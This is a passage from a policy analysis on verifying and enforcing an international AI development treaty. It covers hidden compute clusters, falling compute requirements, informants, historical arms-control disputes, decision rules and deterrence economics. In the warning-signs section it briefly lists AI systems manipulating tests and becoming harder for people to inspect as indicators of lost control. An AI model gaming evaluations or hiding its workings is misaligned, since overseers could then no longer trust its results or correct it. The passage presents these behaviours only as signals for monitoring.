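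Sales records give a rough upper bound on undeclared computing capacity. Epoch AI could not link about 4.5 million chips to a particular company, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of them, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Nobody is likely to have put all of those in one place. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is, so the bound is reliable only if owners are honest about where their chips are.

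Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 if a state actively tries to hide them. They say researchers have barely studied active concealment. The size of a hidden cluster within this range matters because, in the earlier examples, 100,000 H100s reached the assumed danger level of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 145 days, while 10,000 needed about four years.

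One of the few detailed studies of a hiding place, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), examines whether a state could run 100,000 H100-equivalents under water. An undersea cable could supply the power, and cold water makes cooling easy. Repairs are the main obstacle. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour, and technicians cannot reach into a sealed capsule on the seabed to reseat a loose connection. A rich state could still install many spares and accept the delays.

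Once the capsules were running, satellites would probably not detect their heat except in shallow, calm water. Building them would be much easier to notice, because perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cable, and commercial ships broadcast their positions. Teague and colleagues conclude that a violator would more likely build underground or disguise the site as a factory. On land, too, the best time to look is probably during construction, before the building hides the machinery.

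Building underground doesn't guarantee secrecy. Iran built a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, and the American, British and French leaders exposed it in September 2009, before it began operating. Their intelligence services had been following the project for years. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often such sites are detected, because nobody knows how many have never been found.

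A state could instead divide its chips among small sites and train one model across them. Internet providers could look for the resulting traffic between sites, although *The Closing Window* warns that a competent adversary might disguise it. Baker and colleagues argue that extremely dispersed training would probably also need many accomplices, any of whom might reveal it.

### Falling compute requirements

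Detection that works today may not work for long, because the same task may come to need far fewer chips. If a task needs 10,000 chips now and compute requirements fall threefold a year, it will need about 1,100 in two years. If they fall sixfold a year, it will need about 280. The table assumes that training time stays the same. Its last column gives the time until the task needs only 16 chips, the size of the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored.

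| Yearly fall in requirements | Chips needed after one year | After two years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6,700 | 4,400 | 16 years |
| 3-fold | 3,300 | 1,100 | 5.9 years |
| 6-fold | 1,700 | 280 | 3.6 years |
| 10-fold | 1,000 | 100 | 2.8 years |
| 60-fold | 170 | 3 | 1.6 years |

The fall also shortens the time a cluster of fixed size needs to reach the danger level. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, would need four years to reach the level assumed today. After two years of threefold progress a year, the equivalent run would take about 160 days, and after two years of sixfold progress a year, about 40. The other parties in the earlier examples needed 65 days to decide and act, so in the sixfold case they would be too late even if they noticed the run on its first day.

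The estimate of threefold a year is old. Anson Ho and colleagues calculated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of two- to sixfold. Newer estimates are higher and vary much more. *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, cites a range of three- to sixtyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models with earlier ones that had used more compute to reach the same performance. It found yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but it had few data points and describes the method as quite unreliable.

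Some evidence suggests that a halt would slow the fall. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two innovations may account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more as training runs get larger. Much of the apparent progress would then come from companies using more compute each year. If that is right, a small hidden cluster would gain less than the table suggests, and a cap on training would itself slow the fall. But the argument relies on extrapolation and covers a period before developers began to get large gains from post-training. It would be prudent to test an agreement's detection plans against a tenfold yearly fall and not to rely on a threefold one.

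Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have almost no chance of finding the hidden chips that could run it. *The Closing Window* notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. Inspectors would be searching for hardware that fits in a single cabinet, and even if they found it, the owner could have another copy of the model stored elsewhere.

### Informants, interviews and spies

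As clusters shrink, human sources should lose value more slowly than satellites, because people who work on a secret project know about it whatever its size. However, a smaller project employs fewer people, and its managers can choose them more carefully. Scher and Thiergart still expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking a wide range of claims.

In a programme like the one Baker and colleagues describe, an employee would report privately, and only about possible violations. This would protect legitimate secrets better than a leak to a newspaper. Protecting the employee from their own government would be harder. A credible offer would probably have to include money, asylum and a way out for the employee's family. As a precedent, the UN Security Council's November 2002 resolution on Iraq allowed inspectors to take Iraqis and their families abroad for interviews.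 Baker and colleagues also suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews, which might reassure a state that fears its rival's spies.

AI may make spying both more important and more difficult. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, argues that cheap technical surveillance and large amounts of disinformation will increase the value of human sources. It also observes that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their agents.

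Informants can also be wrong, or lie. An Iraqi informant known as Curveball made up a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States used it in its case for war in 2003. The first response to a tip about a hidden cluster should therefore be to inspect the address.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's formal documents, secretly ran the largest known violation. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), the Soviet Biopreparat network operated from 1973 to 1991 and employed over 50,000 people. It produced large quantities of anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile.

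In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Biological Weapons Convention gave other members no right to inspect the site, so nobody could settle the matter. From 1987 members exchanged annual reports on their laboratories, but no one checked the reports.

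The scale of the programme became clear only when insiders left. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 during a trip to France. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, left for the United States in 1992. That year the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation, which Finke cites as an example of a party confessing to a treaty breach.

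The first important defector took 16 years to arrive, although the case is often told as a success for defectors. Suppose that only 1% of the programme's 50,000 staff understood its purpose. Those 500 people over 16 years produced one useful defector per 8,000 person-years. At the same rate, a secret AI project with 200 informed staff would have only a 2.5% chance of producing a defector in its first year. The comparison is crude, because few Soviet citizens could travel, whereas AI engineers often change employers and countries, and no one was offering Soviet scientists a reward and a safe way to report. But an agreement that relied on spontaneous defections would still depend on luck. Regular interviews, foreign travel and guaranteed protection would have to raise the rate many times over.

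### Checking for banned research

Human sources matter even more for enforcing a ban on research, since researchers can test many ideas on a few chips, which satellites can't detect. *The Closing Window* proposes keeping track of the people who could advance the frontier and interviewing them regularly about their work. There are relatively few of them, so a government might struggle to recruit the best into a secret programme without others noticing their absence.

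In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Under a research ban, however, everyone would stop publishing on the forbidden subjects, so a lack of publications would be much weaker evidence of secret work. Inspectors would learn more from where researchers work, who pays them and whom they work with.

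The workload would be manageable. Interviewing 10,000 researchers twice a year means 20,000 interviews, which 100 interviewers could do at about four a week each. The results would depend on how well people lie. Suppose that 20 of the researchers belong to a secret project. If each interview has a 10% chance of exposing it, their 40 interviews a year would expose it about 99% of the time. If coaching cut the chance per interview to 1%, the overall chance would fall to about 33%. Even that estimate may be optimistic, because colleagues who have rehearsed the same story are likely to succeed or fail together at deceiving interviewers.

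Three things would undermine the system. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to take part, or governments could refuse access to classified programmes, as they might with military data centres. The most serious would be AI systems that can do the research themselves, because a project using them would have few staff to interview. According to *The Closing Window*, developing such systems would also make restraint far harder. A research ban is therefore easiest to check before AI takes over most of the research.

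### Is AI arms control impossible to verify?

Some critics think the problem has no solution. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, ranks weapons technologies by how easy they are to detect. Nuclear programmes are the easiest because they need reactors, enrichment plants and rare materials. Biological weapons are harder, but a violator may still have to order suspicious DNA, run trials or vaccinate its own population. He considers AI the hardest because its chips are commercial products, its methods are public, and "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" for a determined actor. From outside, he argues, a dangerous training run looks like any other computing.

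Koonin's argument is persuasive about small projects and about purpose, since no satellite image shows what a data centre is computing. But under an agreement that requires parties to declare every large cluster, inspectors don't need to know its purpose, because an undeclared cluster is already a violation, just as an undeclared enrichment plant is. Koonin also understates the equipment involved. His example is a model with 70 billion weights trained on a rented cluster. Meta trained a model of that size on about 15 trillion fragments of text, which implies around 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would occupy 10,000 H100s for 18 days, and the company renting them out would itself be under inspection.

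Journalists, courts, building permits and disgruntled employees expose much more in a democracy than in a closed state. If the United States and China accepted identical rules, outsiders would probably find a hidden American cluster sooner than a hidden Chinese one. Better tracking of chips from the factory would narrow the gap, since it doesn't depend on a free press. China also has reasons to suspect the United States, which has many more chips and large classified programmes.

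Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary. According to a footnote, an AI model wrote most of the section containing this claim and they edited it, though they make a similar claim elsewhere in the article. Their best evidence is smuggling. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading the manufacturers of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips about where the servers would go. Chinese organisations have also sought access to restricted chips through cloud services.

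These cases show that chips get past current controls, which makes the hidden stock larger. They also raise doubts about the remedy Dodge and Hochberg prefer, in which the United States denies China advanced chips altogether. Denial also depends on knowing where chips go, and it would have to work without any Chinese cooperation. Their historical example, Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles, shows a failure of enforcement rather than detection, because the other powers knew about the breaches and chose not to act.

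David Sacks, the Trump adviser who thinks nobody could verify a deal with China, contrasts AI with the Cold War nuclear rivalry, according to the Associated Press. Verification had a mixed record in the Cold War. American satellites could count missile silos, but the same intelligence services missed most of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, for 16 years. An AI project's size largely determines which case it resembles, since a cluster of 100,000 chips is more like a field of silos than a laboratory, and the reverse is true of a cluster of 1,000.

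Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful. They think verifying many kinds of AI agreement is likely to be feasible, even soon, given strong political will. Imperfect detection can still deter. In the previous section's example, an attempt was worthwhile only if its chance of success was above about 9%. Suppose that satellites, chip records and human sources each have a 60% chance of exposing a large project in time, and that they fail independently. The project would escape all three about 6% of the time, so a state that knew the odds would not try. For a project of 1,000 chips, satellites and chip records might each have only a 10% chance, with human sources still at 60%. The project would then escape about 32% of the time, and the attempt would look worthwhile.

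The percentages are guesses, but they suggest where the disagreement lies. Those who think detection is good enough are probably right about large projects today, but the sceptics will be right about frontier training in general once it needs only 1,000 chips. If the requirement starts at 10,000 chips and falls threefold each year, that will take about two years. If it falls tenfold each year, it will take one. An agreement that leaves research unrestricted would have to accept that detection will no longer be good enough after that point.

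Governments have already had to choose between imperfect verification and none. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The US ambassador correctly objected that a violator could still hide significant work in undeclared facilities. The treaty still has no inspectors, and the United States and Russia have continued to accuse each other of violating it.

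## Deciding that a violation has occurred

A state that suspects a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention can complain to the UN Security Council. The United States and Russia both have vetoes there, so neither can get a ruling against the other, however good its evidence. Evidence has no consequences until a government acts on it, and governments often have reasons not to. Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, described this general problem in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?" His earlier study for RAND, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains.

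### Why governments look away

Iklé expected the injured country to hesitate, because a firm response might endanger policies that mattered more to it. He put little faith in world opinion, since people forget quickly. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, adds that many states don't feel threatened by a given violation. Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in North Korea's breach, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's.

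Some governments also find it easier to dispute the evidence than to join in a punishment, and American mistakes have given them reasons to doubt it. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins, known as "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. Many American allies were not convinced, and scientists later found that many of the samples were bee droppings. Roberts also cites the Sudanese pharmaceutical plant that the United States bombed in 1998 without persuading critics that the plant had made weapons.

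Governments would have the same motives under a frontier AI agreement. A government may not want to upset trade talks, expose a spy or invite inspectors into its own laboratories in return. It would be safer to agree on the procedure in advance, while nobody knows who the first suspect will be.

### Who decides, and what happens if nobody does

Drafters have to choose who decides, by what majority, on what standard of proof and by what deadline. They also have to choose what happens if the deadline passes without a decision.

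| Who decides | How a decision passes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each state for itself | Its government makes up its mind | Other states may not believe it |
| A technical body | Its director or a panel of experts rules | It may lack the authority to confront a major power |
| A council of members | By consensus or by majority | Consensus lets the accused block a ruling; major powers may refuse to join under majority rule |
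| The UN Security Council | Nine of 15 votes, with no veto from a permanent member | Five states can protect themselves and their friends |

An agreement can combine these, but each extra stage takes time. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, four years and four months after the plant was revealed.

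The rule that applies until the council reaches a decision may matter more than the size of the majority it needs. That rule could be that a suspicious training run stops unless the council agrees to let it continue, just as a chip licence expires unless it is renewed. Delay would then cost the operator money instead of helping a violator, and an innocent operator would have a reason to hand over its records quickly.

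### How often a flagged site is real

Suppose that inspectors have 10,000 suspect sites and that 100 of them contain violations. A test catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent sites. It would flag 95 sites with violations and 495 innocent ones, so a council that treated every flag as proof would be wrong about 84% of the time.

A second check of the same quality, with independent errors, would flag about 90 of those 95 violating sites and 25 of the 495 compliant ones. A site flagged by both checks has about a 78% chance of being in violation. That figure depends heavily on how common violations are among the sites tested, which nobody will know.

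| Real violations among the suspect sites | Chance that a site is real after one flag | After two independent flags | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 78% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 27% | 87% |

The second check has to use a different kind of evidence. If the first test uses satellite images to detect cooling equipment and the second measures heat, both may flag a smelter. If the second test also flags half of the innocent sites that the first one flags, the chance that a twice-flagged site is a real violation drops from 78% to 27%. A shipping record or an employee's testimony would be more useful than another satellite image.

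Requiring several flags also lets more violators escape. One test misses 5% of violating sites, requiring two flags misses almost 10%, and requiring three misses 14%. Inspectors also shouldn't ignore a site that fails the first check and passes the second, because with these error rates it is as likely to be a violation as it was before testing.

### Holding measures before certainty

Courts usually demand more proof for graver charges. In its 2007 ruling on genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice said that charges of exceptional gravity require fully conclusive evidence. This standard protects the accused from being wrongly found responsible for a grave offense. But if it were applied to training runs in progress, the runs suspected of being most dangerous would continue the longest, because they would require the most proof to stop.

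The parties can avoid this by deciding whether to hold a run separately from whether its owner has broken the agreement. Let C be the harm done by acting against an innocent party, and B the harm prevented by acting against a guilty one. Acting is worthwhile, on average, when the chance of guilt is above C/(B + C). If B is 99 times C, that threshold is 1%. After a single flag, when the chance of guilt is 16%, a hold is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent when the party is guilty is more than about five times the harm it would do to an innocent one.

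Even if B is the end of civilisation, the formula doesn't automatically justify a drastic response, because C is also very large when a wrongful attack could start a war. The formula mainly supports cheap measures that the parties can undo. An operator can save a training run, pause it for ten days and resume with little lost except time. For a cluster of 100,000 H100s, at the MIRI draft's 2025 price and with a five-year working life, those ten days use up about $17 million of the chips' value. If five innocent operators have to pause for every guilty one, compensating them on that basis would cost nearly $90 million per real violation. Lost business could multiply that figure, but the cost would still be small compared with the irreversible harm prevented.

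A hold also stops progress toward breakout. In the earlier example with 250,000 chips, the training run finished three weeks before the response did. A hold on day 14 would have left 44 days of training still to do, however long the council took to decide.

An operator's refusal to accept a hold would be evidence of a violation. Suppose 90% of innocent operators would accept one but only 30% of violators would. A refusal would then raise the chance of a real violation from 16% to about 57%. The agreement could also make refusal itself a violation, so that the parties wouldn't have to prove what the chips had been doing.

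Holds work best at declared sites, where someone can withhold chip licences or cut the power. At a suspected secret site, the other parties may be able to do little more than watch the exits and demand entry.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to place new early-warning radars on the edge of their territory, facing outward. In July 1983 an American satellite spotted a ten-storey radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. It had been under construction for several years. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* (1985), a press report in the CIA's archive, reports that the radar was more than 450 miles from the nearest border and did not face it.

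The Reagan administration called the radar "almost certainly" a violation in January 1984 and a definite one in February 1985. Soviet officials replied that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. But in a December 1986 note, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland.

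No arbiter could settle the dispute, and admitting the violation became a question of pride. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* quoted an ambassador who said the Americans were determined to make the Russians "lose face", and the Russians were equally determined to avoid it. Moscow let American visitors tour the site in 1987, and in July 1988 offered to dismantle the radar if Washington would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years. The Americans were slow too. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that a Pentagon-led study of possible responses was still unfinished five years after the discovery. The official who described the study thought a major decision just before the November election was highly unlikely.

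According to Asia Times, the United States kept up the pressure by making other arms talks depend on progress over the radar. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament that the station was "an open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The Soviet Union agreed to demolish the radar, which had never operated, and the treaty survived.

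Patience worked, but it took more than six years. The United States could wait because the radar was unfinished, easy to watch and useful only as part of a much larger defence. Even the first public finding came about six months after detection, longer than the 145 days that 100,000 H100s would need to reach the assumed danger level. The dispute also shows the trouble with exceptions based on purpose, such as exemptions for medical models, so operators should have to obtain them before a run starts.

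### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a much faster procedure. Any member can demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land and must let them into the site within 108 hours of landing. They then have up to 84 hours to inspect it. If they landed 12 hours after the notice, they would finish within eight and a half days of it, unless both sides agreed to extend the visit.

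The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all members of the treaty's Executive Council, 31 of 41, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accuser and the accused can't vote. The accused may still cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms the inspectors enter.

No public record shows that any state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia and asked the treaty's inspectors to confirm which chemical had been used, but it did not demand an inspection in Russia. Demanding an inspection is risky for the accuser. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because someone moved the evidence, the accused state can claim to have been cleared. It may also demand an inspection in return.

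The procedure may still have deterred some violations, though there would be no record of them. But after nearly three decades without a request, the first one would be a more serious accusation. Routine use would help. Under New START, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, and for most of a decade they did so regularly without accusing each other of anything. An AI agreement could require each major power to make a minimum number of surprise visits a year, some of them chosen at random, so that a request need not imply an accusation.

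### Snapback in the Iran deal

The 2015 Iran deal reversed the effect of the veto through a mechanism known as snapback. Any participant in the deal could notify the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran.

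Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned on schedule at the end of the month. Iran, Russia and China refused to accept that their return was legal.

Once the three European governments triggered the procedure, it worked as its designers intended. But Iran had been openly exceeding the deal's limits since 2019. The governments had held back in the hope of saving the deal, and they acted only seven weeks before the option expired. By then Israel and the United States had already bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The restored sanctions did not bring Iran back within the limits, and in October it declared that it was no longer bound by the deal.

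In August 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, the United States tried to trigger "snapback", the deal's process for restoring UN sanctions. The attempt failed because most Security Council members said the United States was no longer a participant and so could not start the process. An AI agreement should therefore state whether a party that has withdrawn, or has broken the rules itself, can still bring a complaint.

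| Case | If nobody decides | Speed of the procedure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | The disputed activity can continue | No deadline | Admission after six years; the radar never operated |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | The inspection goes ahead | About eight and a half days | No known request since 1997 |
| Iran snapback | Sanctions return | 30 days | Sanctions restored six years after Iran first exceeded the limits |

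The last two procedures were designed to be fast, but both relied on a government choosing to start them. Reversing the default resolves deadlock inside a council, but it doesn't help when governments ignore a suspected violation. To address that, the procedure has to start automatically, for example when a flagged site remains unexplained after five days.

### A council of two rivals

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues gives an accused party 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the Executive Council orders a challenge inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime.

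The Council itself has no deadline, and its consensus rule would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues say they modelled their inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed its most useful feature, which is that a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Convention's executive council votes to stop it. Their draft also requires the inspected party to approve the inspectors, although lists agreed in advance should prevent long arguments over who they are.

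In the draft's other version, *If Anyone Builds It* has the council of fifteen seek consensus for 24 hours and then vote, with eight votes enough for an inspection. This is quick, but an inspection still can't happen with only seven votes.

Under the MIRI draft, any party may act even if the Council is blocked. If it has "credible evidence" of forbidden work aimed at ASI, it may take "Protective Actions", which can include sabotage and military strikes. The Council reviews the action only afterwards, and by consensus. The draft calls these actions a last resort and says sanctions should normally come first. An attack should require much stronger evidence than an inspection, but the draft's standard for a challenge inspection, "credible information", sounds much the same, and the draft defines neither phrase.

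The draft lacks a strong measure between a blocked complaint and unilateral action. Its technical body can order a training run to pause, but either power can veto the order. However, either power's inspectors can refuse to approve a medium-sized run before it starts. Negotiators could extend that rule by letting either power alone order a short hold on a flagged cluster, which could be lifted early only if both agreed.

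This would be open to abuse, so each country would need a limited allowance. If the United States could hold 1% of China's chip-days in a year, and China has the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to it, the United States could hold a 100,000-chip cluster for about 41 days, enough for four ten-day holds. A violator might lure its rival into wasting the allowance on innocent sites, so holds that turned out to be justified should not count against the allowance.

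Inspectors would need to choose sites with the same care, because the MIRI draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory. At the error rates in the example, 20 visits would find about three violations if each site had one flag and about 16 if each had two independent flags. Inspectors should normally run a second check before visiting a site, unless the suspected cluster is so large that waiting would be dangerous.

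### Warning signs that trigger a pause

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two governments agree in advance on signs that a dangerous capability is approaching faster than safeguards can keep up. They would also agree on which development steps must slow or pause when those signs appear, before anyone reaches the capability. Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks this does not require shared values, because neither country gains from losing control of its own systems.

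Wagman's examples are rapid growth in AI's share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress toward dangerous biological or cyber abilities, unusual increases in computing, and methods that make it harder for people to see what a system is doing. In an earlier commentary, Wagman (2026) called it "surrender" to wait until after a catastrophe to govern.

Under the proposal, a government can pause because an agreed indicator has passed its limit, without admitting that it cheated. That is much easier than the confession Washington wanted from Moscow in the Krasnoyarsk dispute. The proposal would also start the clock without requiring another government to accuse anyone, provided that the indicators are precise enough. Governments could argue over whether growth in computing is "unusual", but not over whether computing has doubled in 90 days, as long as both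 sides can see the measurements.

False alarms would remain a problem. Suppose that each of the five indicators has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year and a 60% chance of detecting a real approach to danger, and that the indicators are independent. If one indicator were enough to trigger a pause, the agreement would catch 99% of real cases but cause a needless pause in 23% of quiet years. If two were required, it would catch 91% of real cases and cause a needless pause in about 2% of quiet years. One indicator could trigger a closer look and a short pause, and a second could trigger a longer pause.

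Neither government is ready to read the indicators. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* reports that no US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The White House Accord sets no reporting deadlines, and the main federal testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has more power over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies, and many of its best specialists work in institutes that cannot demand access to the most advanced models. New York's law will require notification within about 72 hours, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. But it covers only incidents, and several of Wagman's signs would appear before any incident.

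IST's *Ahead of Beijing* describes a method, borrowed from intelligence agencies, for spotting early signs that people are losing control of an AI system. The method's developers presented it in Shanghai and Beijing. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that compliance is the rational choice. For the warning signs to help with this, both governments would need the legal power to collect the data from their own companies and a way to check each other's figures. Otherwise a company could delay a pause by not reporting that an indicator had passed its limit.

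## Setting sanctions that deter before the harm occurs

Wagman hopes to make compliance the rational choice. To do that, the other parties have to convince a potential violator that it will lose more than it gains by breaking the agreement. If a successful violation would be irreversible, they have to impose that loss before the violation succeeds.

### The ordinary condition for deterrence

The standard theory comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from spending their time and money on something else. For someone who cares only about average outcomes, punishment deters if

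chance of punishment × size of punishment > gain from the offence.

If the gain is 10 and the authorities punish one offender in four, the punishment has to be worth more than 40.

If offenders are indifferent to risk, only the chance of conviction multiplied by the size of the penalty matters, so a government could save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more harshly. But people who enjoy risk respond more to the chance of conviction than to the penalty. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States that fit this pattern. Leaders willing to bet their country on a secret AI project may well enjoy risk too.

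### What changes when success is final

In Becker's model of crime, catching a thief the next year deters theft as much as catching him the next day. If a violation is irreversible, the other parties can punish only a failed attempt, so deterrence depends on their chance of stopping the violation in time.

Call that chance s, the sanction after a failed attempt S, and the gain from success G. An attempt brings G with probability 1 − s and costs S with probability s, so the sanction deters if

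sS > (1 − s)G.

| Chance of stopping the violation in time | Sanction needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
| 99% | More than 0.01 |
| 90% | More than 0.11 |
| 75% | More than 0.33 |
| 50% | More than 1 |
| 25% | More than 3 |
| 10% | More than 9 |
| 0% | No sanction is enough |

The sanctions in the lower half of the table are probably too large to impose. If a government expects to dominate the world, its rivals have no penalty nine times as large as that gain.

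Earlier detection usually deters violations more than a heavier penalty does. Suppose a violator gains 100 if it succeeds, loses 30 in sanctions if it is stopped, and has a 50% chance of being stopped. An attempt then brings an average profit of 35. Raising the sanction by a tenth, to 33, cuts that profit by 1.5, while raising the chance of stopping the violation by a tenth, to 55%, cuts it by 6.5.

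Faster decisions have the same effect. In an earlier example, the parties detected nine out of ten violations after 14 days and needed another 65 days to decide and act. A training run on 250,000 H100s took 58 days, so s was zero and no sanction could have deterred it. If the parties could decide in one week instead of five, they would stop nine out of ten such runs, and a sanction worth a little over a ninth of the gain would deter them.

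A sanction also deters only if the would-be violator expects the other parties to impose it. Once they have stopped an attempt, the danger is over and they may prefer to resume normal trade. If a government thinks there is a 40% chance that the other parties will impose a sanction that would do it 100 units of harm, it will treat the sanction as 40 units of harm.

Sanctions should also give a violator a reason to stop partway through. Suppose again that G is 100 and S is 30, and that a state in the middle of a forbidden run thinks the others have an 80% chance of stopping it. If it continues, it expects to lose 4, so it will give up only if the penalty for surrendering is below 4. Once it puts their chance below about 77%, it won't stop even for a full amnesty. The parties should therefore offer lighter treatment to a state that stops, and make the offer as soon as they detect the run.

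### When success might destroy the violator

G is smaller if the violator might lose control of what it builds. Suppose a government values a successful breakout at 100 and its own survival at 1,000. The table shows how the government's expected gain depends on how likely it thinks success is to destroy it. The table also shows the sanction needed to deter an attempt if the other parties have an even chance of stopping it.

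| Believed chance that success destroys the violator | Expected gain from success | Sanction needed at s = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | More than 100 |
| 1% | 89 | More than 89 |
| 5% | 45 | More than 45 |
| 10% | −10 | None |

Persuading this government that the risk is 5% rather than 1% would roughly halve the sanction needed to deter it. In this example, beliefs about the danger matter as much as penalties. If the government put the risk above about 9%, it wouldn't want to succeed even without a sanction.

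But deterrence depends on how dangerous the potential violator itself believes a breakout would be. If ten governments could each attempt one, the sanctions have to deter the government that thinks the danger is smallest. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to deter even actors who wrongly think that recklessly built ASI would benefit them.

Fear of a dangerous AI system also restrains a state less if it expects a rival to build the same system anyway. The state would then face the danger even if it complied, so the danger would no longer be a reason to comply. Verification helps because a state that can see its rivals complying knows that its own violation would create the risk.

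Governments could try to narrow their disagreement about the danger by running safety tests jointly and sharing the results. This would be slow, and each side would suspect the other of exaggerating the danger to hold it back. The parties also need to influence what potential violators believe about their chances of being caught. A satellite that would catch every violator doesn't deter anyone who doesn't know about it, but revealing how it works would help violators avoid it. A reasonable compromise would be to publish how often inspectors found computing clusters that had been hidden to test them.

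### Why liability is not enough

Each government could make the AI developers in its country pay for the harm they cause and let them choose their own precautions. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that should guide the choice between such liability and direct regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

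The formal version, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows how liability weakens. A company takes as much care as it would if the harm were equal to

chance of a lawsuit × the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller.

Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets could cause $10 trillion in harm and would have a 50 per cent chance of being sued for it. The company will behave as if the harm were $50 billion, 0.5 per cent of the true figure. If the harm left nobody able to sue, the company would behave as if there were no harm.

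Regulation has a different weakness in the model. The regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. Using both regulation and liability is generally best, because the companies that could do the most harm then take more care than the rules require. But when companies could pay for only a tiny part of the harm, liability adds nothing, and they take only the care the rules require.

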